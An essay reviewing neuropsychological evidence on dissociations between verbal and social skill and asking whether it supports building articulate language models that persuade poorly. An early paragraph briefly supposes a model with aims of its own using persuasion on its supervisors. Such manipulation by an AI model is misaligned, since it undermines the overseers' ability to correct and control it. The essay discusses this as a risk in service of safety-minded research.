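# Do human dissociations between social and verbal skill carry over to language models?

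## What separates social skill from verbal skill in people?

Speaking well and dealing well with other people are different abilities. They usually develop together, since children learn both from the same conversations, but neurologists and psychologists have described many people who have one without the other. Some people who can hardly form a sentence after a stroke can still work out what a companion believes. Some fluent talkers lose track of what a listener knows or wants, or don't notice when the listener has had enough. Researchers usually offer four explanations. The two abilities may depend on separate brain systems; a person may lack the motivation to engage with others; emotion may fail to guide what the person does; or the difference may lie in the body, in the voice, facial expressions and timing that people rely on for much of their communication in person.

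These cases now matter in practice because of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what people want from these programs is clear explanation. Skill at changing minds is more worrying, because a government or a fraudster could use it on millions of people at once, and a model with aims of its own could use it on the people who supervise it. If strong verbal skill can exist without strong persuasive skill, developers might be able to build articulate models that persuade poorly. People who hope for this often point out that some eloquent people never win anyone over, and suggest that the same might be true of machines. How far the human cases support that hope depends on what separates the two abilities in people.

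Here, verbal skill means producing and understanding well-formed, appropriate language, including vocabulary and clear explanation. Social skill means reading other people's beliefs and feelings and acting on that reading effectively. A person can read others well but still respond badly. Persuasiveness is how much a message or conversation changes a listener's attitude or behaviour, compared with a control group. It overlaps with social skill but is distinct from it, since a perceptive, tactful person may persuade nobody because they never try, and a crude leaflet may persuade many people.

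Research on social skill often covers theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels, and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, "it's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window. Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a false-belief task. A character puts an object in one place, someone else moves it while the character is away, and the person taking the test predicts where the character will look for it. Anyone who answers with the object's true location has failed to separate the character's belief from their own.

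A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired or weak while another is spared. A single dissociation may only mean that the impaired ability is harder, so any damage shows up there first. A double dissociation, a pair of cases in which the impaired and spared abilities are swapped, makes that explanation much less plausible. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, illustrate this with one person who loses language but can still reason, and another who loses the ability to reason but keeps language.

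The other half of the comparison is the language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers that developers train in two stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, through the network and adjust the numbers little by little so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This stage doesn't reward the network for pleasing or convincing a reader, though the text contains many examples of people doing both. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. They give it examples of good replies, reinforce its own replies that people or other models rate well, and set it problems whose answers a program can check. Post-training turns a network that will continue almost any document into one that behaves like an assistant with a fairly steady manner.

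Each of the four causes can act while a skill is being learned or while it is being used, and research on people often doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a child born deaf has great difficulty learning to speak, while an adult who goes deaf at forty goes on speaking, so hearing matters much more for learning speech than for using it. If the same is true of emotion or motivation, a learner who acquired the same skill in some other way might never need it. If the skill instead depends on emotion or motivation every time it is used, a learner who lacks it will perform worse, however they acquired the skill.

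### Separate brain systems

In most people, language depends on a group of areas on the side of the left frontal and temporal lobes, called the language network because they respond to language and little else. Researchers can find the network in a single person within minutes using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The person reads sentences and then strings of pronounceable nonsense, and the researchers look for areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. A review by Fedorenko and colleagues combined such maps from 806 people. The same areas respond to speech, writing and sign, and they work in both producing and understanding language. They respond at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else in the review's comparison, which included music, arithmetic and faces. They barely respond to eye contact or the gestures that accompany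 speech, both of which are important in dealing with people.

Thinking about minds engages a different network. Its best-known part lies at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, above and behind the ear, and the right-hand side is the most specialised. This network responds when a person considers what somebody thinks or wants, whether the information comes in a story, a picture or a film, and it does not respond to faces or voices as such. The two networks cooperate. Sarcasm and indirect requests engage the theory-of-mind network along with the language network, and so does conversation, more than monologue does. (Researchers on language models have taken over a related contrast, between formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, using it to reason, recall facts and deal with people.)

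Earlier imaging studies had complicated this picture by finding that language areas became more active when people read about somebody's false belief. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network*, re-examined the question with 151 participants. They located the language areas in each participant individually, because the position of these areas varies between people, and then used two theory-of-mind tasks. In the verbal task, participants read short stories about a character with a false belief or, for comparison, about a photograph showing a scene that did not exist. Both kinds of story describe a mismatch with reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a person who is mistaken. In the non-verbal task, participants watched a short film, and the researchers compared moments that prompt thoughts about a character's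 beliefs with moments of ordinary social contact, physical pain or purely physical events.

The language areas responded more to the false-belief stories than to the photograph stories, but showed no such preference in the film. Shain and colleagues then tested whether the false-belief stories were simply harder to process as language, using measures such as surprisal (how unpredictable a word is given the words before it). Controlling for these differences reduced the effect by 84%. The small remaining effect is weak evidence that language areas reason about minds, because it did not appear in the film. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports a matching pattern in 43 participants, using longer, more natural material. The theory-of-mind network tracked stories and silent films alike when they were rich in mental states, but tracked a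 plain expository text only weakly.

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. To find that out, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006) describes PH, whose grammar was severely impaired. The impairment extended to sentences with embedded clauses, such as "she thinks that the keys are in the drawer", the constructions most closely tied to theory of mind in studies of children. PH still scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks and on a wordless second-order task, which requires following what one person believes about another person's belief. Two patients with similar damage had already shown that they could do the simpler, first-order reasoning.

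These tests measure only understanding. Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, came closer to testing full social skill by having four people with severe aphasia send and interpret messages without words. The patients tailored their signals to the recipient and recognised what their partners intended, showing the same signs of considering another person's mind as healthy people do.

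*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* objects that the patients in well-known case studies of severe aphasia had mostly lost grammar and could still match single words to pictures well above chance. On this view, they may have kept enough inner speech to reason with, and the proper test is a person who can no longer produce meaningful language at all. The objection is about reasoning in general, and it is weaker against Willems and colleagues, whose patients included people with global aphasia, which damages comprehension as well as speech. It is still a good reason not to treat PH as a person without language.

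*Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia*, from Boston University's Center for Brain Recovery, reports results from two nonverbal false-belief tasks given to 44 people, most of whom had mild aphasia and were more than five years past their stroke. In the "reality-unknown" task, participants do not know where an object is and have to infer its location from the behaviour of a character with a mistaken belief; 22% were impaired. In the "reality-known" task, participants know where the object is and have to set that knowledge aside to predict the character's behaviour; 36% were impaired. Many people with aphasia therefore do have trouble with theory of mind, and the single cases make the group look less impaired than it is.

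But if language damage had caused these failures, people with worse aphasia should have done worse, and the researchers found no significant link between the two. This was a weak test, because most cases were mild and severity varied little. An exploratory analysis of the 34 participants who had MRI scans pointed instead to disease of the brain's small blood vessels. Theory-of-mind problems are also common after strokes of all kinds. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, a review, gives rates between 15% and 64% across studies. Stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than the borders between brain networks, so one stroke can damage several networks. For that reason, Fedorenko and colleagues give little weight to cases in which language and another ability fail together, and much more to cases in which only one fails.

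The best recent evidence on the other side comes from a disease that gradually destroys language. Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, showed wordless videos to 14 people with the disease and asked them to judge whether each story ended appropriately. The patients were less accurate than 20 healthy people when the ending depended on a character's false belief. The best predictor of their accuracy was how well they could repeat simple and complex sentences, and the second-best was executive function, the ability to hold things in mind and switch attention. The Boston group did not find this link with language. However, a correlation among 14 people with a spreading disease cannot show which loss caused which, and repeating sentences also requires memory.

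A double dissociation also requires people whose language survives while their social understanding suffers. Some people with damage to the right side of the brain fit this description, since such damage tends to spare basic language but make it hard to understand what a speaker means. Suazo, Blake and Schnur (2026), in *Theory of mind predicts conversational success in early right hemisphere stroke recovery*, studied 33 people with such damage, typically five days after the stroke. Each participant talked with a member of the research team while the two looked at slightly different pictures, and the score was the number of differences they found together. Success depended on keeping track of what the partner could and could not see, and performance on a nonverbal false-belief task predicted it. This is unusually direct evidence that theory of mind matters during conversation, although the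 study measured how well the pair shared information, not whether one changed the other's mind.

These findings concern skills in use, but language and theory of mind depend on each other much more while they are being learned. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* cites a study in which mothers described pictures to children aged two to four. Children whose mothers talked more about thoughts and feelings later did better on a false-belief task, even after the researchers controlled for the children's age, language and earlier theory of mind. The children's early theory of mind did not predict more such talk from their mothers, which suggests that the talk helped the children develop theory of mind. PH's case fits this if grammar helps children form the idea of a false belief and adults can then use that idea without grammar.

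Experiments in which adults reason about beliefs while a second task occupies their grammar also suggest that most people don't rely on language for this reasoning. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* reports an exception in adults with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis on the autism spectrum. They still seemed to rely on language, perhaps using verbal skill to compensate for weaker social intuition.

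Language and theory of mind can rely on separate brain areas in young children, even if children learn both from the same conversations. Kelly Hiersche, David Osher and Zeynep Saygin scanned 42 children aged three to nine while they listened to sentences and watched a silent cartoon, and found separate areas for the two skills with no overlap, as in adults. Neuroscience News' *Language and Empathy Have Distinct Origins in the Developing Brain* reports that they also found no sign of the areas moving apart as individual children grew. Because even the youngest children had already had three years of conversation, the scans cannot show whether the areas were separate at birth.

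Language and theory of mind can also work well without separate brain areas. *FMRI studies of the relationship between language and theory of mind* (Paunov, 2019) describes EG, who was born without a left temporal lobe. EG's language had moved to the right hemisphere, into areas that serve theory of mind in other people, and the two functions overlapped more than usual. Yet EG's basic language and pragmatics both appeared fully intact. The two systems are usually separate, which explains why a stroke can remove one ability and leave the other. But in a healthy brain, this separation alone does not make anyone articulate and socially inept.

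### Motivation

A person may be able to understand others but have little motivation to do so. The best-known theory based on this idea concerns autism, a developmental condition that clinicians define by differences in social communication together with repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Autism often comes up in discussions of verbal skill without social skill because some autistic people have large vocabularies and explain things very well.

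The social motivation account traces the difference to reward. An infant who finds faces and voices less rewarding pays less attention to them, and so gets less practice at interpreting them. Unruh and Mosconi (2026), in *Reward processing differences in autism*, note that from as early as twelve months, autistic toddlers turn less readily towards faces or towards someone calling their name. The account treats weak theory of mind as a consequence of low social interest, whereas older theories treated it as the cause. *Social ‘wanting’ dysfunction in autism* describes the process as depriving a child of chances to learn. The account is therefore mainly about learning. By adulthood, a lack of practice could leave a gap in skill that a sudden increase in interest would not close.

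If autism involves a specifically social lack of reward, as the theory suggests, autistic and non-autistic people should differ in their brain responses to social rewards but not to money. Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders* by scanning 212 autistic people and 181 others, aged 7 to 31, as they pressed a button as fast as they could when a screen flashed. Before each flash, an arrow showed whether a quick response could win a reward, which was a two-euro or two-pound coin in one version of the game and a picture of a smiling woman in the other. While waiting for either reward, autistic participants showed less activity than the others in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to expected rewards. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that their results did not support theories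 tying autism to social reward in particular.

The result does not quite refute the theory, because a stranger's smile on a screen is a weak social reward. Unruh and Mosconi think the strongest support for the theory comes from an experiment with pictures chosen for each participant. In a brain region that tracks value, autistic people responded less than others to familiar faces but about as much to objects they liked. The wider evidence is inconsistent. Pooled studies show that autistic people respond more weakly than others when anticipating a social reward but, in some of the same regions, more strongly when looking at it.

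Other critics reject the premise that autistic people are socially uninterested. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* sets out three objections from Jaswal and Akhtar's (2018) *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*. First, autistic people commonly report that they want friends and company. Second, behaviour that looks like indifference can have other explanations. Third, social motivation depends partly on other people, whose responses to how interested someone appears shape what that person does next. The anti-ableism article also mentions several trials that used the hormone oxytocin to try to make social contact more rewarding, which found either no benefit or harm.

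If the difficulty comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, it might vanish when autistic people talk to one another. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* reports an experiment in which 311 people passed a message from person to person in chains. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains passed it on equally well. This result contradicts the idea that autistic people are poor at passing on information, and does not replicate an earlier finding that mixed chains do worst. Rapport, however, was higher in the non-autistic chains.

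People with Williams syndrome look like the reverse case. A missing stretch of chromosome 7 causes the condition, and *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome* estimates that it affects about one birth in 7,500. People with the syndrome have an average IQ of around 55, yet they speak fluently. They are also strikingly friendly, even to strangers. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* describes a questionnaire study in which people with Williams syndrome scored higher for sociability than typically developing people, based on parents' answers, and autistic people scored lowest.

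People with Williams syndrome eagerly seek company, but this does not make them socially skilled. Katsarou and Kyvrakidou (2026), in *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, reviewed nine studies and found consistent trouble with managing a conversation and fitting one's language to the occasion. People with the syndrome also have difficulty keeping friends. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* describes the profile as high social motivation with weak social cognition, or understanding of other people. This suggests that motivation is not enough to produce social skill, even with time and practice.

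Williams syndrome is a weaker example of verbal skill surviving alone, although writers have often used it that way. *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* cites many later studies that found specific difficulties with language itself, beginning with the sounds of words, and fluent conversation can hide such difficulties. An IQ of 55 also means that the social difficulties may be partly due to general intellectual disability.

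Much less is known about how motivation affects the use of a skill once it has been learned. People who become apathetic after brain damage provide some evidence, since they learned their social skills normally and lost their drive later. *Exploring social cognition in patients with apathy following acquired brain damage* compared a small group of these patients with non-apathetic brain-damaged patients and found no difference on false-belief tasks. On the reality-known task, where patients have to set aside what they know, the apathetic patients scored 9 and the others 8. The comparison had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect, so it rules out very little. A bigger sample would also not fix the problem that the examiner supplies the motivation by asking the patient where the character will look. At home nobody asks, and an apathetic husband who could work out that his wife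 is upset may never try.

### Emotion

Emotion could matter to social skill in two ways. It might help people choose by making some actions feel bad before they have had time to reason about them, and it might lead them to give weight to other people's feelings when they choose. Evidence on each comes from different groups of patients.

The classic case of the first kind is a man known as EVR. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with parts of both frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985). Eight years after the operation, his measured intelligence was still superior and his conversation was normal. But since the operation he had lost jobs, gone bankrupt in a business with a partner his family had warned him about, and divorced twice. He could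 take hours to decide where to have dinner.

His knowledge of social life was intact as well. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*, asked EVR to think of ways out of awkward situations and to predict how people would react. He did as well as the comparison group or better. His difficulty was in acting on what he knew. Damasio proposed that people normally associate options with bodily feelings from past experience, so that a bad option makes them slightly uneasy, and that damage like EVR's breaks this association. In support of this, patients with such damage show unusually little change in skin sweating, a standard sign of emotional arousal, when they look at disturbing pictures.

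The main dispute is whether those feelings actually guide decisions. Much of the evidence came from a card game in which healthy players seemed to avoid the losing decks, and to sweat when about to draw from them, before they could explain why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned players more closely and found that those who played well could generally report which decks were better. Conscious knowledge might therefore be enough to explain good play, and the sweating might only accompany it. But this wouldn't explain EVR's troubles in everyday life, since he had plenty of conscious knowledge.

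Damage early in life has different effects. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) described two young adults who had suffered similar injuries before the age of sixteen months. They behaved as badly as patients like EVR, or worse. Unlike EVR, they also did poorly when asked to reason aloud about social and moral problems. Emotion, or at least this part of the brain, seems to be needed both to acquire social knowledge and to act on it later. Two people are a very small sample, but almost no other evidence separates these two roles as clearly.

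Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, often with considerable surface charm. Psychopathic offenders could understand what other people were thinking but responded less to their distress. In *Theory of mind in the psychopath* (1996), James Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders an advanced test involving lies, bluffs and white lies, and found no difference between the groups. In *The psychopathic individual* (1997), Blair and colleagues measured the skin responses of 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 others as they looked at pictures, and found that the psychopathic men responded less to pictures of people in distress.

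People with psychopathy may be able to share other people's feelings even when they don't do so spontaneously. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands stroking, hitting or pushing each other away. The offenders had weaker activity than 26 other men in brain regions that respond both to one's own experience and to someone else's. When the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Their weaker response is therefore partly a matter of inclination, which makes it harder to separate an emotional explanation from a motivational one.

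Psychopathy is a reason to doubt that articulate language models will persuade badly, because a lack of shared feeling does not seem to stop people from persuading others. Stephen Porter and colleagues (2009) found that, among 310 Canadian prisoners, the psychopathic ones were about two and a half times as likely as the rest to get conditional release, although they did worse once they were out. Parole boards weigh more than a prisoner's performance at a hearing, so charm may not fully explain the difference.

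### The body

A face-to-face conversation contains far more than its transcript. The same sentence can be a joke or an insult depending on the tone of voice, and a speaker who sees a listener frown knows to back up. Somebody with excellent language and a good understanding of others might still come across badly because their face shows little expression or their timing is off.

Timing is the easiest of these to measure. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, recorded questions and answers in ten languages from five continents. The most common gap before a reply was no more than about a fifth of a second. That is too short to plan a sentence, so people must start preparing their answer while the other person is still talking. Emma Templeton and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*,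 found that people felt more connected to partners who replied faster. Outside listeners also thought the partners were more connected when the gaps were shorter, even when the researchers changed nothing else.

Physical presence affects whether people comply with a request, which is close to persuasion. Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns (2017), in *Ask in person*, had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a survey. Everyone used the same script, but half asked face to face and half by email. Asking in person was 34 times as effective, though the people writing emails had been just as confident. Because the script was the same, a difference in verbal skill cannot explain the gap, and a difference in social skill cannot easily explain it either. An emailed link from a stranger looks like a fraud, and an email is much easier to ignore than a person standing in front of you, so the result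 may have more to do with trust and embarrassment than with anything the speaker's face or voice conveyed.

A stronger claim about the body is that people understand an expression partly by copying it and feeling the other person's emotion in their own faces. People with Moebius syndrome provide a test of this claim, because they are born with facial paralysis and have never been able to smile or frown. In *Facial mimicry is not necessary to recognize emotion*, Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto (2010) showed photographs of expressions to 37 people with the syndrome, who recognised them as well as a comparison group did. So people can learn to recognise expressions, and continue to recognise them, without copying them with their faces. But the photographs showed strong, posed expressions, which are easy to recognise, and small disadvantages might show up only with the faint, brief expressions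 of ordinary life. People with facial paralysis do face a different social obstacle, since others may mistake a still face for coldness.

The presence of another person can also affect verbal learning. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) had nine-month-old American babies play with a Mandarin speaker for twelve sessions. Afterwards the babies could tell apart two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan could. Other babies got the same material on video or as sound alone and showed no learning on the test. Infants apparently need another person present to learn some things that a recording contains. Adults routinely learn from recordings and books, so this need may be specific to infancy, or it may depend on what holds an infant's attention.

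Very little of the evidence for any of the four causes bears directly on persuasion. Most of it comes from false-belief tasks, brain scans and photographs of faces, so it measures how well people understand minds. That understanding is only weakly related to everyday social success. *Heterogeneity thwarts autism explanatory power* cites a meta-analysis by Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues in which theory of mind accounted for only 4.5% of the variation in social functioning. The studies of survey requests and parole decisions come closer to persuasion, but neither tested the verbal skill of the people making the requests. Psychologists have compared how well different people persuade, but they have seldom tested persuasion in the patients on whom the case for dissociation rests. PH, for example, could follow what one person believed about another's belief, but nobody reported whether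 PH could persuade people.

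## When does a finding about people apply to a language model?

The hope for articulate models that persuade poorly rests on an argument from people to machines. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people have strong verbal skill and weak social skill.
2. Particular causes, such as separate brain systems or a lack of motivation, explain this.
3. Something in language models does the work of at least one of those causes.
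4. Verbal skill and social skill are the same abilities in a model as in a person, so a test of either measures the same thing in both.
5. Therefore a language model can also have strong verbal skill and weak social skill.

People usually state only the first and last lines of the argument. Patients such as EVR support the first line fairly well, but less well if social skill has to include persuasiveness, which researchers have hardly tested in such people. The argument is most likely to fail at the premises in between.

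### Does a double dissociation reveal separate systems?

The evidence that separate brain systems cause the human pattern comes partly from brain scans and partly from double dissociations, such as the contrast between PH and some people with right-hemisphere damage. Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation as a sign of two modules, each doing one job, because damage to a single component that did both jobs should harm both.

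Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged this reasoning with a connectionist network, a small simulation made of simple units joined by adjustable connections. The network had learned to read 40 words. Letter units sent signals through an intermediate layer to units for features of meaning, which sent signals towards units for speech sounds. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones.

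Plaut then found that removing connections between the letters and the intermediate layer mostly harmed the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed the reading of concrete words. Two patients show the same contrast. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Yet every word in the network passed through the same layers, with no separate components for abstract and concrete words. Abstract words have fewer features, so they got less help from the clean-up units and depended more on the direct path from the letters.

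Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only letters, meanings and the connections between and among them. They trained ten versions on 80 words, including similar pairs such as "rope" and "role", and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but in some copies it harmed concrete words more, so the same kind of damage in the same place could produce either half of a double dissociation. The replication was only partial, because damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words disproportionately.

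*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* offers a statistical explanation for results like these. If researchers damage enough copies of one network, the copies' performance will follow a bell curve, and the copies at its two ends will look like patients with opposite problems. This possibility is a problem for a field that relies on single cases, because the patients with the most striking contrasts become the best known.

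Bullinaria defends the older inference, at least in part. In a very small network, one unit can contribute so much to performance that it is practically a module, so removing it has erratic effects. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater simulated larger networks, in which many units contributed to each response, the apparent double dissociations shrank to single ones, and the items that were harder to learn were lost first. Bullinaria allows an exception, in which frequently trained items that break the rules dissociate in both directions from rare items that follow them.

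Bullinaria replies to Plaut that the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the only disagreement is over whether to call those places modules. On this reading, a double dissociation shows that two abilities depend unequally on different parts of a system, which is a much weaker claim than that each ability has its own system. Chater takes a similar middle position, rejecting any general rule for inferring the structure of the mind from double dissociations but accepting that evidence from particular patients can still count against particular theories.

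The case for separate language and theory-of-mind networks in people holds up fairly well despite this dispute, because scans of healthy brains support it independently. Plaut's result gives mild support to the idea that the two skills could separate in language models. It shows that a network can lose one ability and mostly keep another without having a separate part for each, so failing to find a "social module" in a language model would not rule out such a separation. But Plaut's network read concrete and abstract words from a 40-word vocabulary, which is a very different task from using language eloquently or tactfully.

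### Do the causes match?

Scientists often have to apply a finding from one group to another that they can't study as freely. They test chemicals on rats to learn their effects on people, and they try out a welfare programme in one town before introducing it in others. In *Across the boundaries*, Steel (2008) discussed when this is reasonable, a question he called the problem of extrapolation. The problem arises because the two groups almost always differ in ways that could change the result.

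The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out that this oddly makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the two groups. A stricter policy is to require evidence that the same mechanism operates in both. But to get that evidence, researchers have to study the mechanism in the group they wanted to learn about, and by then they may already know the answer, which would make the original finding redundant. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle.

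Steel's solution was to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where a difference would probably change the outcome. Trott recounts Steel's main example, the aflatoxins, which are poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and it would be unethical to feed them to people to see which animal we resemble. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to human risk without following the whole path from poison to tumour in a living person.

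The same method works on the human causes of weak social skill. According to the social motivation account of autism, for example, low social interest leads to less early practice with faces and voices, so practice is the stage to compare. In pretraining, developers choose the text, and the network cannot skip conversations or spend longer on encyclopaedia articles. A model may still have something that resembles motivation, but low interest cannot weaken its social skill by reducing its practice during pretraining.

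Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, argues that redundancy comes in degrees. One way to judge how much an original finding still contributes is to imagine the opposite result and see how much the conclusion would change. Suppose a large experiment showed that a fluent model barely changed anybody's mind. If neurologists then discovered that they had misdiagnosed every patient in the literature on dissociations, nobody would need to revise their view of that model.

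For a language model that already exists, direct evidence replaces evidence from patients unusually quickly. Researchers use rats because they can't do the experiment on people, but they can do almost any experiment on a model. They can have it talk to thousands of volunteers and measure the volunteers' attitudes afterwards, and if they have access to its inner workings, they can switch parts of it off.

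The human evidence is more useful for thinking about future models than current ones. Tests of today's models can't fully show whether developers could build an articulate model that persuades poorly, because developers haven't been trying to build one. Human cases can at least suggest what to try. For example, someone impressed by the case of EVR might look for a way to weaken the link between a model's knowledge of social life and its choices while leaving that knowledge intact.

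### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Even where a cause seems to match, the comparison fails if "social skill" means one thing in people and another in models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025) that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests designed for people, and they describe two mismatches.

A psychological test designed for people can be mismatched to a language model in two ways. The first is a mismatch of population. Psychologists develop a test on a sample from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They check that answers to related questions correlate in that sample, and that the scores predict how members of the group behave. A language model doesn't belong to the group, so these checks don't apply to it. The second is a mismatch of construct, the trait that a test is supposed to measure. Psychologists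 developed their idea of extraversion, for example, by observing people, who have bodies and social lives. A model might not have this trait, or might vary in ways that psychologists have no name for.

Sühr and colleagues express the requirement with a standard equation from the theory of testing. A test-taker's answer to question *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

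where ξ is the amount of the trait, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the question reflects the trait, α<sub>i</sub> is a baseline and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Comparing scores between two groups makes sense only if the test has measurement invariance. This means that test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they come from. A false-belief question could easily violate this. In children, λ<sub>i</sub> may be high, because a child has to work out what the character believes. If a model has seen hundreds of similar stories with their answers, λ<sub>i</sub> may be close to zero, and a perfect score would then say little about its theory of mind.

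Tests designed for people can mislead researchers about language models even when the models' scores are related to one another much as people's are. For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. As in people, models that scored higher for racism also tended to score higher for sexism, with a correlation of 0.47 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters. The models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more prejudice in these tasks. One likely reason is that a blunt question about women or race triggers the caution that models acquire in post-training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. False-belief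 stories don't raise sensitive subjects, so tests of social understanding may not fail in this way.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) sets a more basic requirement, that a test is valid only if the trait exists in whatever takes the test and differences in the trait cause the differences in score. Lin's example is a model that agrees with the statement "I worry about the future". In a person, anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and nobody has shown that current models have either. Lin also describes an experiment in which relabelling two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences, so those preferences are probably not traits.

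In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid Lin's demand by applying trait names to models only as labels for regular patterns in what the models write. This lets researchers ask whether two patterns occur together or separately in models, but it doesn't justify using explanations from people, because those explanations concern whatever produces the patterns.

These objections mostly don't apply to persuasiveness. Researchers usually measure it by asking listeners about their attitudes before and after a conversation, and the listeners are people answering questions designed for people. If a fluent model fails to change their attitudes, it has persuaded them poorly, however it works internally. The mismatches therefore weaken claims about a model's theory of mind much more than claims about its effect on an audience.

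### What follows if the causes are missing?

If models have nothing like any of the causes of these dissociations in humans, we can learn very little about models from the patients. Social and verbal skill could still dissociate in models for other reasons, so losing this argument for a dissociation would not give us evidence that the two skills must rise and fall together.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Imagine a person who at first thinks it 50% likely that the two skills can separate in models, and who then reads about the human cases. They give a 20% chance that models share the human cause. If models do share it, they would be 90% confident that the skills can separate. If models don't, the human cases are irrelevant and they would stay at 50%. Their overall belief is now

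0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

so the human evidence has raised it from 50% to 58%. If they later learn for certain that models lack the cause, they go back to 50%, which is where they were before they had heard of any patients. To drop below 50% they would need a separate reason to think that the skills are tied together in models, such as evidence that the same training always improves both.

The rise is small because this person thinks it only 20% likely that models share the cause. To reach 75%, they would have to think it about 63% likely.

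The calculation is also based on a single human cause, but there are four candidates, and one match might be enough. If each had an independent 20% chance of carrying over, the chance that at least one did would be 59%, and belief in separability would rise to about 74%. But the four are unlikely to be independent, because a discovery that models are generally less like people than they seem would count against all of them. So the answer would be somewhere between 58% and 74%.

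### Copying people from text

A model might also show the human pattern by imitation, without human causes such as brain damage or a lack of interest in other people. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Collins proposes to Elizabeth Bennet in long, correct sentences and takes her refusal as encouragement. Novels, letters and online arguments contain many people like him. Pretraining on such text can teach a model to produce polished sentences that reflect a misreading of the listener.

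A network that imitates tactless text might do so with or without social understanding, and the text alone won't always show which. To write Mr Collins's tactless speeches, Jane Austen had to know what Elizabeth was feeling and exactly how he would misread it. A network that can continue those speeches convincingly may have to keep track of the same things. But with forum posts by people who really are tactless, a network could pick up their manner without representing what they have missed.

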